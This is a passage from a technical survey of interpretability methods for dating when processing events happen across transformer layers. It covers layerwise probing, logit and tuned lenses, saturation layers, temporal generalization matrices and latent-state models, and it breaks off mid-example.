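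They chose eight labelling tasks from this tradition and trained a series of probes for each. Probe $P^{(\ell)}$ could use layer $\ell$ and all the layers before it, combined with learned weights. The gain from layer $\ell$ is then

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \text{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)}),$$

and the expected layer for the task is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

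$$\bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta^{(\ell)}}.$$

If the score is 60 at layer 0, 70 at layer 1 and 90 from layer 2 on, the gains are 10 at layer 1 and 20 at layer 2, and the expected layer is $(1\times10 + 2\times20)/30 = 1.7$. The formula leaves out examples that the probe can label correctly from the starting vectors alone and examples that it never labels correctly. For the rest, it gives roughly the average layer at which the probe first labels an example correctly. Tenney and colleagues call it a pseudo-expectation because their score, F1, is not an average over examples.

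In the 24-layer version of BERT, parts of speech came first, followed by constituents (phrases), dependencies (grammatical links between words), semantic roles (who did what) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The 12-layer version gave the same general order.

The results already suggested a mixture of easy and hard inputs. For many tasks, probe performance improved most in layers 1 to 7, but a probe with access to the whole model gave most weight to layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, since simple word statistics are enough to guess many cases early, while harder cases need much later layers. The probes correctly labelled many names of people, places and organisations at layer 1 and others over a long tail of later layers, so the low expected layer for names reflects the easy majority.

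They also followed single sentences through the 12-layer model. In one sentence, about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the early probes labelled Toronto as a place. Later probes identified it as the thing that was smoked, and the entity label changed to an organisation, the team, only after that. In another sentence, the probes first labelled "today" as a date and then "china today" as a television network, after which its semantic role also changed. So a semantic role can be identified before a supposedly lower-level label, such as entity type, is final.

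It is unclear how often this happens. Tenney and colleagues selected ambiguous sentences because 89% of part-of-speech tags were correct at layer 0. They counted a sentence as ambiguous if more than one item had a top-scoring label whose probability averaged 0.7 or less across the layers. The order of the probes' decisions also can't show that BERT used the semantic role to correct the name.

### Seven tasks in 196 orders

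In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) reproduced the main findings but disputed what they meant. They suspected that the order partly reflected context length, the smallest number of tokens a model must process to make the prediction. They measured it as the distance from the first to the last token involved. For a name, this is the length of the name, while for a pronoun it includes everything between the pronoun and the phrase it refers to.

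They tested seven of the tasks on the 12-layer model, leaving out part-of-speech tagging. The expected layer rose as they included longer contexts in the test data, especially for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relation classification. They then grouped the examples by context length, in ranges three tokens wide. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than names within every range. The order reversed when they compared dependencies spanning nine or more tokens with names spanning three to five, as in the example of A and B.

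Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 different orders of the seven tasks by varying the context lengths in each task's test data. This undermines an order based on a single set of test data. However, seven tasks can be arranged in 5,040 ways, so about 96% of the possible orders never appeared. The count also includes extreme test sets, in which all of a task's examples fall into whichever range of context lengths suits the order. It therefore reflects how much the order could change if someone chose the data deliberately, and ordinary datasets would produce far less variation.

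### Correcting for context length

Slobodkin and colleagues treat context length as a mediator, a variable through which a cause has part of its effect. The choice of task affects the context lengths, and these in turn affect the expected layer. To remove that part, they calculate the natural direct effect (NDE), the gap between two tasks when both have the context lengths of the first:

$$\text{NDE}_{t_1 \to t_2} = \sum_c \big(\bar{E}[\ell \mid c, t_2] - \bar{E}[\ell \mid c, t_1]\big)\, P(c \mid t_1).$$

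Here $\bar{E}[\ell \mid c, t]$ is the expected layer of task $t$ within the range $c$, and $P(c \mid t_1)$ is the share of task $t_1$'s examples in that range. In the example of A and B, with difficulty in place of context length, the correction gives $(16-14)\times0.8 + (8-6)\times0.2 = 2$ layers, which is the true gap.

On BERT, the correction moved one pair of tasks 1.24 layers further apart, to more than 50 times their original gap, which must have been only about 0.02 of a layer. It brought another pair closer by 0.73 of a layer, or 86%, and reversed the order of the tasks in some pairs. For comparing several tasks, Slobodkin and colleagues recommend the simpler method of plotting the expected layer separately for each range of context length.

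The correction only accounts for factors that someone has measured, and rare or ambiguous words could distort the order just as context length does. If the gap between two tasks varies with context length, the NDE also depends on which task supplies the weights. These weights are approximate, because the formula weights each range of context lengths by its number of examples, while each range affects the overall expected layer in proportion to the gains it contributes.

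If distance is part of what makes coreference hard, comparing tasks at equal distances doesn't show where BERT usually resolves pronouns, because pronouns often refer to something far away. Even within one range of distances, the expected layer is an average, so it is the same whether every onset is at layer 8 or half are at layer 4 and half at layer 12.

### The same problem along the text

Comparing inputs at the same token position causes similar errors. The fifth token may be the subject of one sentence and the verb of another, so an average over fifth tokens mixes different kinds of processing. In 2022, Niu, Lu and Penn examined this problem with GridLoc, a probe that accounts for token position as well as layer. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) summarises their findings as showing that some of the layer effects reported earlier may be artefacts of position and training dynamics.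 An apparent order of layers could therefore partly reflect where in the sentence a probe finds its information, or how the probe's training went.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured the errors caused by pooling positions. Automatic circuit discovery searches for the few connections inside a model that carry out a task. It scores each connection, or edge, by how much the output would change if the edge carried its value from a contrasting input. Many methods then pool positions by adding up an edge's scores across all of them.

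Summing an edge's scores across positions can make an important edge rank too low. If an edge scores +100 at one position and −95 at another, its total is only 5, and an edge that scores 10 once will outrank it. Summing can also make an unimportant edge rank too high. An edge that scores 15 at each of ten positions totals 150, so it will outrank one that scores 100 at a single decisive position.

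Haklay and colleagues checked for both effects in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model must choose between two names. They ranked the edges with and without cancellation between positions, and 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed. When they applied the same method to different subsets of the data, only 3.9% differed. The same comparison for inflation gave 17.5% and 3.6%.

The method scores each edge at each position, including the edges through which attention carries information from one position to another. On a task where all sentences share a template, its circuits matched the model's behaviour about as well as before, with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

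To compare sentences of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues first divide each sentence into labelled spans, so that "war" in one and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They call the set of labels a schema. They add up an edge's scores within a span and then average over sentences, which aligns the sentences by role instead of token position. The labels have to fit how the studied model processes a sentence as well as how a reader would divide it. In sentences about a war's starting and ending years, a language model asked to write the schema put all four digits of the starting year into one span. When the researchers gave it the tokens that most affected the studied model's answer, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as their own schema did.

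A schema requires the spans to come in the same order in every sentence, and it does not align the layers. Each edge still connects components in particular layers, so if a head in layer 9 does a job for one sentence and a head in layer 12 does it for another, averaging across the sentences weakens both scores. Researchers cannot label layers by role in advance, as they can label the words of a sentence, because they are still trying to find those roles.

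### Layerwise probing in 2025 and 2026

Probing every layer is still common, but recent papers interpret the resulting curves more carefully. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) ran the broadest of these comparisons, probing ten models, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B, for 58 properties of words, from frequency in everyday language to emotional tone. To control for accidental correlations, they subtracted the performance of probes trained on shuffled labels and called the difference selectivity.

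Each word's vectors came from three sources: the word alone, the word in a fixed question about its meaning, and an average over 50 natural sentences containing the word. The choice of source changed the results about as much as the choice of model. Isolated words gave later and more pronounced peaks, whereas words in context gave flatter curves that stayed at 80 to 90% of the peak through much of the network.

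The flat curves are hard to interpret. If the meaning of a word becomes clear at layer 8 in one sentence and layer 16 in another, averaging the vectors over 50 sentences will blur the onset in the probe's input. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed question also gave flatter curves and uses only one sentence per word.

Frequency and similar properties still peaked earlier than emotional and sensory ones. In one respect this evidence is stronger than the original BERT result. Tikhomirova and Wulff built a word list with as much overlap as possible between the 58 properties, so different test sets are less likely to have created the order. The agreement between models is uneven, though. For the vectors averaged over sentences, they report that the rank correlation between any two models exceeds 0.30, but some of the values they plot are as low as 0.23.

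Their summary measure also differs from the expected layer. It is a centre of mass, which weights each layer by how far its selectivity exceeds that of the worst layer. If a property becomes readable at layer 8 and stays equally readable to layer 24, its expected layer is 8 but its centre of mass is 16. A property can have an early centre of mass because it appears early or because it fades early, so the order that Tikhomirova and Wulff found may not be the order in which the properties first become readable.

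Other recent results are also evidence against assuming that each processing stage occurs at a fixed depth. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), probes trained to recover the input token did well in the earliest layers, worst around the middle, and somewhat better later on. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a smooth progression from word forms to meanings. *When Models Know More Than They Say* cites a 2024 study by He and colleagues, who found grammatical features throughout GPT-2's layers, varying with the complexity of the sentence. Input-dependent timing would produce that kind of variation.

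*How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes to predict how many tokens a model still had to write. On maths problems in Qwen3-4B, most of the improvement came in the middle third of the layers, but a probe that could use all the layers outperformed every single-layer probe. This could mean that the best layer differs between inputs, although combining several noisy readings of the same information would also help. Earlier work had found layers 8 to 15 of another model most informative, and *How Much is Left?* treats the location as dependent on the setup. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a high decoding score also does not show how much the information shapes the representation.

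### One stage that looks like several

Fixed alignment makes sharp boundaries look fuzzy or puts them in the wrong place. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and find boundaries where the work hasn't changed. Suppose a model recognises a plural subject at layer 8 in every sentence and keeps that information to the end, but switches to a new, unrelated direction for storing it at layers 12, 16 and 20. A probe trained at layer 8 will drop to 50% accuracy at layer 12, even though the information is still there. A researcher who groups layers by whether they share a direction will count four stages, although the model has only kept the same fact in different forms.

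Some measurements are more vulnerable to this than others. The cosine similarity between successive hidden states, which Pandey and colleagues used, drops whenever the vector changes direction, whatever the reason. CKA, by contrast, stays the same when all the inputs' vectors rotate together, and the tuned lens can correct for such changes layer by layer.

The usual remedy is to train a new probe at every layer, but this hides whether the code stays the same across layers. In this example, the separate probes would all score 100% from layer 8 on, as they would if the direction had never changed.

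### Training at one layer and testing at another

Neuroscientists faced this problem in brain recordings. King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, recommend training a classifier at each moment of a recording and testing it at every other moment. The results form a square matrix of training times against test times. The diagonal holds the usual results, from training and testing at the same moment. The other cells show whether a classifier trained at one moment works at another.

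In simulations, three cases looked the same on the diagonal: one process maintaining a signal, a chain of different processes, and one process switching off and coming back. They differed in the full matrix, where the maintained signal filled a square, the chain left a narrow band along the diagonal, and the returning process produced extra patches away from the diagonal.

The same method works on a transformer, with layers in place of moments, because every layer reads from and writes to vectors of the same size. The two made-up models of plural subjects give very different matrices. In the variable-timing model, the code appears anywhere from layer 8 to layer 16, depending on the sentence, but is always the same. In the changing-code model, it appears at layer 8 in every sentence and then changes every four layers.

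| Probe trained at | Variable timing: accuracy at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 | Changing code: accuracy at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 |
|---|---|---|
| layer 8 | 56%, 78%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 50%, 50%, 50% |
| layer 12 | 56%, 78%, 100%, 100% | 50%, 100%, 50%, 50% |
| layer 16 | 56%, 78%, 100%, 100% | 50%, 50%, 100%, 50% |
| layer 20 | 56%, 78%, 100%, 100% | 50%, 50%, 50%, 100% |

With variable timing, accuracy depends only on where the probe is tested, so every row is the same. With a changing code, each probe works only near the layer where it was trained. These accuracies are for probes trained on unlimited, noise-free data. In a real experiment, the probe trained at layer 8 would do worse because only one ninth of its training sentences contain the signal. King and Dehaene found a related asymmetry when they simulated a slowly strengthening signal. Classifiers trained on the strong signal worked better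 on the weak signal than classifiers trained on the weak signal did on the strong one.

A flat column of 78% could come from timing that varies between sentences, or from a stable code that strengthens gradually in every sentence. The matrix shows whether the code stays the same, but only the results for individual sentences can show whether each one switches sharply.

### Where the matrix misleads

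The matrix can fail when the code changes and the timing varies too. Suppose that after each sentence's onset the model uses code P for four layers and then code Q for the rest. At layer 12, four ninths of the sentences are in P, one ninth are already in Q, and the other four ninths haven't begun. A probe trained there can learn both codes, so it will be right every time at layer 20, where every sentence is in Q. This looks like a stable code, yet only one sentence in nine has the same code at both layers. The reverse test shows the difference, because a probe trained at layer 20 learns only Q and scores 56% at layer 12, instead of the 78% that a stable code would give. With noisy data, such a difference may be hard to see. In King and Dehaene's own simulation, variable onsets smeared the matrix in both directions.

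A probe can also fail at another layer simply because all the hidden states have shifted by the same amount. It may then label every subject plural even though the direction separating singular from plural hasn't changed. King and Dehaene therefore prefer the area under the curve to accuracy. This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen plural sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen singular one, so a shift common to all sentences doesn't affect it. A result well below chance suggests that the code has reversed direction.

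Patches away from the diagonal can also mislead. In *Dissociable Components of Information Encoding in Human Perception*, Vidaurre, Cichy and Woolrich (2021) analyzed recordings from 15 people viewing 118 images. A classifier trained about 150 milliseconds after an image appeared did worse at nearby times, then recovered at more distant ones. Researchers sometimes take this pattern as a sign that the brain has reactivated a representation. Vidaurre and colleagues split the signal into an oscillation and a slow drift. The oscillation caused the dip, the drift lasted long enough to produce the recovery, and neither showed a reactivation by itself. We have no reason to expect the same oscillation in a transformer, but the residual stream can also carry a lasting signal together with a changing one. A dip and recovery between layers is therefore weak evidence that a stage has stopped and started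 again.

Vidaurre and colleagues also note that standard decoding assumes the same timing in every trial, and the matrix makes the same assumption. King and Dehaene's partial solution is to train the classifiers in one condition and test them in another. For event A in the earlier example, this would mean training on easy inputs and testing on hard ones. If A leaves a brief signal, the probe trained at layer 6 will work best at layer 14, and the band of good results will lie eight layers off the diagonal. An added, missing or reordered step would leave a different pattern. This comparison requires sorting the inputs into early and late groups beforehand, and averaging still hides any differences in timing within a group.

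## Dating an event in a single input

To assign an onset layer to one input, a researcher must choose what to read from each hidden state and what change in that reading counts as the event. Researchers usually read the hidden states with the logit lens or the tuned lens and look for when the model's final prediction first appears.

Much of this work grew out of early exit, a way of saving computation by stopping at an intermediate layer once the prediction seems settled. In 2021, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur introduced a similar measure, prediction depth, in a study of what makes examples difficult. Geva and colleagues described the saturation event in 2022 as the layer after which a language model's top prediction no longer changes. Belrose and colleagues found that examples a model takes many training steps to learn also tend to be classified in later layers.

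### First crossing or last change

Let $r_\ell$ be the rank that the lens gives, after layer $\ell$, to the token the model ends up predicting. The onset could be the first layer at which this token takes first place, or the layer from which it holds first place to the end:

$$\tau_{\text{first}} = \min\{\ell : r_\ell = 1\}, \qquad \tau_{\text{last}} = \min\{\ell : r_{\ell'} = 1 \text{ for all } \ell' \ge \ell\}.$$

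If the token first leads at layer 5, loses the lead at layer 7 and regains it for good at layer 18, the first crossing is 5 and the last change is 18. The first crossing is too early when the token leads by chance in an early layer, and the last change is too late when the token briefly loses the lead near the final layer.

Both criteria always return a layer, because the final token has rank 1 at the last layer by definition. An onset is therefore not evidence of an abrupt change. Suppose the final token starts 1.05 points behind its rival and gains 0.1 points at every layer. It takes the lead at layer 11 and keeps it, so both criteria return layer 11, even though the gain there was no larger than at any other layer. To distinguish an abrupt switch from a gradual drift, researchers have to look at how the gap between the scores changes around the onset.

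A single average onset can also mislead. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives the full distribution of onsets for a 12-layer model, using the tuned lens on 204,800 tokens. The onset here is the first layer at which the lens's top prediction is the actual next token in the text.

| Layer | Embedding | 1 | 2 to 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 3.5% | 6.2% | 1.2 to 1.4% each | 4.0% | 3.4% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 5.9% | 3.7% | 3.0% |

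On average, the correct token first ranks top at about layer 6.6, counting the embedding as layer 0. But more tokens first rank top at each of layers 1, 8, 9 and 10 than at layer 6 or layer 7. "Lincoln" after "Abraham" ranks top from layer 1, while "second", in a sentence about the speed of light, ranks top only at layer 12. The correct answer ranks top at some layer for 46.9% of tokens, but the model's final accuracy is 39.0%, so for about 8% of tokens the correct answer loses the top rank by the end.

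*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) expresses the position of the last change as a fraction of the model's depth, so that models with different numbers of layers can be compared. Some events, such as a preference for the correct answer, never happen in some inputs. Reporting the share of these inputs separately is clearest, because dropping them makes the distribution look earlier and assigning them to the last layer mixes failures with late successes.

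### How a lens can give the wrong date

The logit lens tends to date events too late because it misses predictions that the output head can't yet decode. On one passage, it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. Across many texts, its average predictions at most layers of that model differed from the model's average final predictions by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average final predictions of Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

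The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects for this with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. In the model from *Darkness Visible*, the tuned lens is right for 16.2% of tokens at layer 6, and the logit lens first reaches that level at layer 8, with 17.0%. The choice of lens alone moves the curve by about two of the model's twelve layers.

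The tuned lens can err in the opposite direction. If the hidden state at layer 10 contains the information needed for an answer that the model computes at layer 20, the lens's learned matrix may compute that answer at layer 10. Belrose and colleagues train the lens to match the model's own output rather than correct answers, so training doesn't push it to learn facts that the model lacks, but the lens can still produce an answer at an earlier layer than the model does.

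Default guesses are another problem, because when a hidden state contains little information about the next token, the best guess is a common word. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, by Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, applied the tuned lens to Pythia 6.9B. After the first layer, more than 75% of the lens's top choices were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers overturned about 80% of these early choices. If the model's final prediction is "the", the first crossing may mark only a default guess that happened to be right.

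Gupta and colleagues argue that the guesses come from the model, because an artefact of training the lens would appear at every layer and this pattern appears only in early ones. However, a lens that predicts common words only when it has little information would produce the same pattern. In a more convincing test, they retrained the lens with the influence of "the" reduced a thousandfold, and "the" was still the second most frequent choice at early layers. The logit lens's top choices at early layers, by contrast, are mostly rare tokens, which the researchers attribute to its failure to decode those layers.

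They also checked one event without relying on a lens. In multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens shows the permitted answers rising to the top ranks before the model chooses among them. To test this, they copied the hidden state from a sentiment question, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", into a question with answers A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the state in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it in a later one. In three of four models, this change came at about the layer the lens had indicated. In Llama 3 8B, the lens dated the event too late because their criterion required every permitted answer to be in the top ranks, and a lowercase letter or the word "neutral" often took one of the places.

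### The order in which the top tokens settle

Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, extended the last-change criterion to lower ranks. Let $t_k(l)$ be the token in place $k$ of the logit-lens ranking after layer $l$ of an $N$-layer model. The $k$-th saturation layer is the earliest from which that place keeps its final token:

$$l^k = \min\{\,l < N : t_k(l') = t_k(N) \text{ for all } l' \ge l\,\}.$$

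In one example from the 48-layer GPT2-XL, "toy" ranks first from layer 44 onward, "ball" ranks second from layer 45 and "ribbon" ranks third from layer 46. A rank settled only in the last layer doesn't count as saturated.

They measured this on 60,000 tokens of news text. On average, first place settled first, then second, and so on down to fifth. To test the order within each token, they counted the pairs of places that settled in the expected order, subtracted all other pairs, including ties, and divided by the total number of pairs. The average was 0.187, so about 59% of pairs were in order. The tendency is modest, but random orders would score below zero because ties count against them. The averages were similar for an image model (0.149) and a speech model (0.210).

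Lioubashevski and colleagues interpret these events as transitions between tasks, in which the model switches abruptly from working on its first choice to working on its second. They trained a simple classifier to identify the current task from a hidden state, and it was right 91.4% of the time in GPT2-XL, compared with 20% by chance. They take the sharp transitions as evidence against iterative refinement, but a ranking changes sharply even when the underlying scores change smoothly.

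Their other evidence comes from an intervention. Within one news text, the model predicts "artist" as the next word at two positions. The prediction settles at layer 25 after "wanted" and at layer 40 after "the". When the researchers took the output of layer 25 at "wanted" and fed it into layer 26 at "the", "artist" settled there at layer 26 instead of 40. This intervention keeps the hidden state at almost the same depth, whereas back-patching moves it to an earlier layer.

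They repeated the procedure on 200 pairs of positions from five texts. The two positions in each pair had the same final prediction, were at most 40 tokens apart and had saturation layers at least 10 apart. States from the saturation layer or up to five layers after it usually made the prediction settle immediately, but states from earlier layers almost never did.

This step is weaker evidence for a switch than it seems, because the copied state contains the answer as well as any signal that the task is finished. In the original run, "artist" stays the top prediction from layer 25 onwards, so it will probably stay on top after the move. A state from layer 23 would carry an unfinished prediction that settles two layers later, so it wouldn't count as settling immediately. Continuing the original computation would therefore produce the same step. A better test would transfer only the part of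 the state that the task classifier uses, without the answer.

### The same order in an untrained network

Lioubashevski and colleagues repeated the measurements on GPT2-XL with random weights, which has learned nothing.

| Measurement | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Average order score | 0.187 | 0.082 |
| Tokens with a positive order score | 67% | 49% |
| Accuracy of the task classifier | 91.4% | 86.1% |
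| Chance level | 20% | 33.3% |
| Share of the distance from chance to 100% | 89% | 79% |

The chance levels differ because the classifier had to distinguish five tasks in the trained model and three in the untrained one. In the last row, which adjusts for this, the untrained network is still close behind the trained one. *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, the version published in 2025, describes the ordered events in its abstract as seemingly intrinsic to the architecture. If they are, neither their order nor the classifier's success can show that training has produced a sequence of tasks.

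The order may have a simpler explanation. Among many random scores with an exponential upper tail, the expected gap between place $k$ and the next is proportional to $1/k$. The expected gap between first and second is therefore twice the gap between second and third, so a small change is less likely to alter which score is first than which is second. Changes also become smaller with depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* points out that in an untrained network, every layer adds a vector of about the same expected length to a growing sum, so later layers change the sum's direction less. First place would therefore tend to settle first even if the network did not perform separate tasks.

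The classifier's accuracy may also be inflated. One token can contribute several nearly identical hidden states from neighbouring layers. If some are in the training data and others in the test data, the classifier can succeed by matching near-duplicates. The researchers' control, which replaced the hidden states with random vectors, wouldn't reveal this. Keeping all the states from each text on the same side of the split would prevent it.

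The choice of inputs can also create some of the order by itself. Lioubashevski and colleagues analysed only tokens whose first place settled within the first 85% of the depth, to leave enough layers for studying what follows. In GPT2-XL, this means layer 40 or earlier, so the slower "artist" prediction only just qualified. Suppose first and second place settled independently and were each equally likely to settle at any layer from 30 to 47. First place would settle earlier in 47% of cases. Excluding cases where it settled after layer 40 raises this to 67%. The significance test shuffles the saturation layers only after the exclusion, so it doesn't correct for this effect. The exclusion doesn't explain the order among second to fifth place, though.

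There is therefore little evidence for learned stages, but predictions settle at very different layers, even for the same word in the same text. Saturation layers also vary in random networks, so researchers still need to show that the timing in a trained model reflects something about the input. One result suggests that it does. When GPT2-XL's first choice was wrong, its second choice was right 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17% if it settled only at the last layer. The early cases may be easier contexts, but the settling layer is still some guide to how far to trust the prediction.

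The task classifier can also be used while the model is running, because it needs only the current hidden state, whereas the last-change criterion requires the later layers. Lioubashevski and colleagues stopped the computation at the first layer that the classifier assigned to the second task. This predicted the next word with 40.0% accuracy and a speedup of 1.185. The best accuracy from the two rival stopping rules was 35.9% with a speedup of 1.126, and 37.5% with almost no speedup.

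### One decision layer for every question

The layer where a model settles on its answer doesn't always vary so much. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, report that models choose their answers to multiple-choice questions at a fixed layer. They used the logit lens to rank the four answer letters at each layer. For each dataset, they averaged the rank of the model's final choice over 100 questions and identified the decision layer as the one where this average improved most. In Qwen3-4B it was layer 25 of 36 on all four datasets, and further training didn't change it.

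Because this is an average, the spread between questions matters. On everyday-knowledge questions, the average rank of Qwen's final choice was 2.42 just before layer 25, close to the 2.5 expected by chance, and 1.01 at layer 25. The final choice must have ranked first at that layer in all but one of the 100 questions, which is strong evidence of a shared onset. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the average rank on a harder exam was still 1.97 at the supposed decision layer. Since no letter can rank below fourth, the final choice did not yet rank first in at least about a third of the questions.

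The event at layer 25 may also be only the conversion of an answer into a letter. All the questions follow one template and have single-letter answers, so Qwen could select an answer earlier, in a form the logit lens can't decode. Accuracy rose more gradually when the answers were labeled with roman numerals, which suggests that the format affects what the measurement detects.

### Does a harder input use more layers?

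Gupta and colleagues found a wide gap between easy and hard predictions. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, both with 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top of the tuned-lens ranking at about layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so near layer 20. When Pythia correctly recalled a fact with a three-token answer, the first token reached the top at about layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. Once the model has written "New York", it needs little further computation to predict "City". The last-change criterion gave similar patterns.

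These dates depend partly on how common the words are, since early default guesses tend to be determiners. Frequency can't be the only factor, because Lioubashevski and colleagues found a 15-layer difference for the same word, "artist". For recalled facts, the main results also cover only correct answers, where answers with several tokens took longer to begin than those with one. This difference disappeared among wrong answers.

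In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts measured instead how much each layer matters to later work, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped a layer for all the tokens up to some point in the answer, then recorded how much this changed what higher layers contributed at later tokens. If $e_\ell$ is the size of the effect for layer $\ell$, their depth score is

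$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}.$$

If four layers have effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2, and if the effects are 1, 2, 3 and 4, it is 3. In tests with 20 examples at each level, the score did not rise for harder maths problems or for questions that chain together more facts.

They also replaced individual tokens' hidden states with an uninformative average, one layer at a time, to find the layer at which the model stopped needing each token. In an arithmetic example on Llama 3.1 8B, the model needed all the tokens until about the middle layer. If it had worked through the steps in order, it should have still needed the tokens for later steps in deeper layers.

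The two sets of results are compatible because the depth score excludes the work that Gupta and colleagues date. The score counts effects on later tokens, and Csordás and colleagues find that the second half of the layers has almost none. Those layers adjust the probabilities for the current token, and many content words settle there. A difficult word can therefore settle at layer 27 rather than layer 12 without raising the depth score. Difficulty also means different things in the studies, since a problem with many steps may still contain mostly predictable words.

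Gupta and colleagues conclude that easier tasks need fewer layers of computation, whereas Csordás and colleagues conclude that models use a fixed amount. Neither group's measurement settles the question. A late date may only reflect small adjustments to the scores. The depth score uses the largest effects over many tokens, so one demanding token in an easy problem could hide a difference among the other tokens. Measuring both quantities on the same tokens would be a fairer comparison.

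A fixed depth of computation doesn't seem inevitable. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on maths problems, later steps used deeper layers in the four examples they examined. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model mostly didn't have this effect.

### Layers and human hesitation

Another way to check whether the dates are meaningful is to compare them with an independent measure of difficulty. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) compares them with human behaviour. It tests 18 language models and two image models in six domains, including state capitals, animal categories and logical arguments. Some items have a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois.

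For each layer, they used the logit lens to calculate $\Delta_\ell$, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. Their "time to decision" is the layer from which $\Delta_\ell$ stays at or above zero. Their "change of mind" measures how strongly the model favoured the wrong answer on the way. If $m$ is the lowest value of $\Delta_\ell$ and is negative, then

$$\text{CoM} = \min(0, \Delta_L) - m,$$

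where $L$ is the last layer. If Chicago leads by 3 in the middle of the stack and Springfield leads at the end, the change of mind is 3. If Chicago still leads by 1 at the end, it is 2.

The time to decision was generally longer when there was a tempting wrong answer. The favoured answer also switched more, except in the tests of gender bias and logic. OLMo-2 13B typically favoured the tempting wrong city in the middle layers and the true capital later. GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 favoured the capital throughout. If a model never comes to favour the correct answer, its time to decision is set to the last layer, so a high average can reflect errors as well as slow decisions.

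The human data included accuracy, response times, deleted keystrokes and the paths people took with a mouse while choosing. Hu and colleagues first predicted these from the model's final output, using its uncertainty and its confidence in the correct answer. They then added one layerwise measure at a time. Many of the measures improved the predictions, and many also helped when the baseline used a middle layer instead of the last. Results were similar with the tuned lens for the models where one was available.

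The path through the layers therefore contains information about what people find difficult that the final probabilities don't. However, many pairs of layerwise and human measures were almost unrelated, and larger models predicted the human measures better on some tasks and worse on others. Hu and colleagues compare summaries of whole trajectories, so their results don't match any model layer to a moment in human thought or show that models and people go through the same stages on the items both find hard.

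### Work that never reaches the output head

All these lens-based dates measure progress towards the model's output. As *PatchLens* (2026) notes, a model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token. In the two-step question about the performer of "Imagine", a lens at the last position shows when "Yoko" appears but may not show that the model identified John Lennon earlier.

Researchers can apply the same criteria to any other measurement that has one value per layer for a single input. For example, one onset could come from a probe's confidence that the subject is plural, and another from its confidence about the sense of an ambiguous word. Comparing these onsets could show the order of events within one sentence, but researchers have to choose each property and threshold in advance.

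## How latent-state models find stages without fixed timing

A latent-state model can learn from the data what each event looks like, whereas a researcher who locates each event separately has to decide this in advance. The model treats every input as passing through the same few latent states. Each state has the same typical pattern of readings for all inputs, but can begin at a different layer in each one. Engineers built many speech recognisers on such models because people say the same word at different speeds.

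### States, transitions and emissions

The best-known latent-state model is the hidden Markov model (HMM). Let $o_\ell$ be the reading after layer $\ell$ and $s_\ell$ the hidden state there. The model has a probability $\pi_i$ of starting in state $i$, a transition probability $a_{ij}$ of going from state $i$ to state $j$ at the next layer, and an emission probability $b_i(o)$ of getting the reading $o$ in state $i$. The joint probability of a set of readings and a path through the states is

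$$P(o,s)=\pi_{s_1}\, b_{s_1}(o_1)\prod_{\ell=2}^{L} a_{s_{\ell-1}s_\ell}\; b_{s_\ell}(o_\ell).$$

The formula assumes that the next state depends only on the current one and that each reading depends only on the state at its own layer. The transition and emission probabilities are the same at every layer, so the model does not tie a state to a particular depth.

If the stages should come in a fixed order, the researcher sets most of the transition probabilities to zero, so that a state can only continue or give way to the next one. With three states, the transition table is

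$$a=\begin{pmatrix} a_{11} & 1-a_{11} & 0\\ 0 & a_{22} & 1-a_{22}\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

An ordered model can't skip a stage or return to one, so it can't provide evidence that stages come in order. To test that, the researcher has to leave the transitions free and see whether an order appears.

### A worked example with six layers

Suppose a reading is high (H) while the logit lens's prediction is still uncertain and low (L) once the prediction is confident. The latent-state model has two ordered states, "early" and "late". Every input starts in "early", stays there with probability 0.8 at each step, and never leaves "late" once it gets there. A high reading has probability 0.9 in "early" and 0.2 in "late".

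One input gives the readings HHLLLL. If it switches to late after layer 2, the joint probability is

$$(0.9\times 0.8\times 0.9)\times 0.2\times 0.8^4 = 0.053.$$

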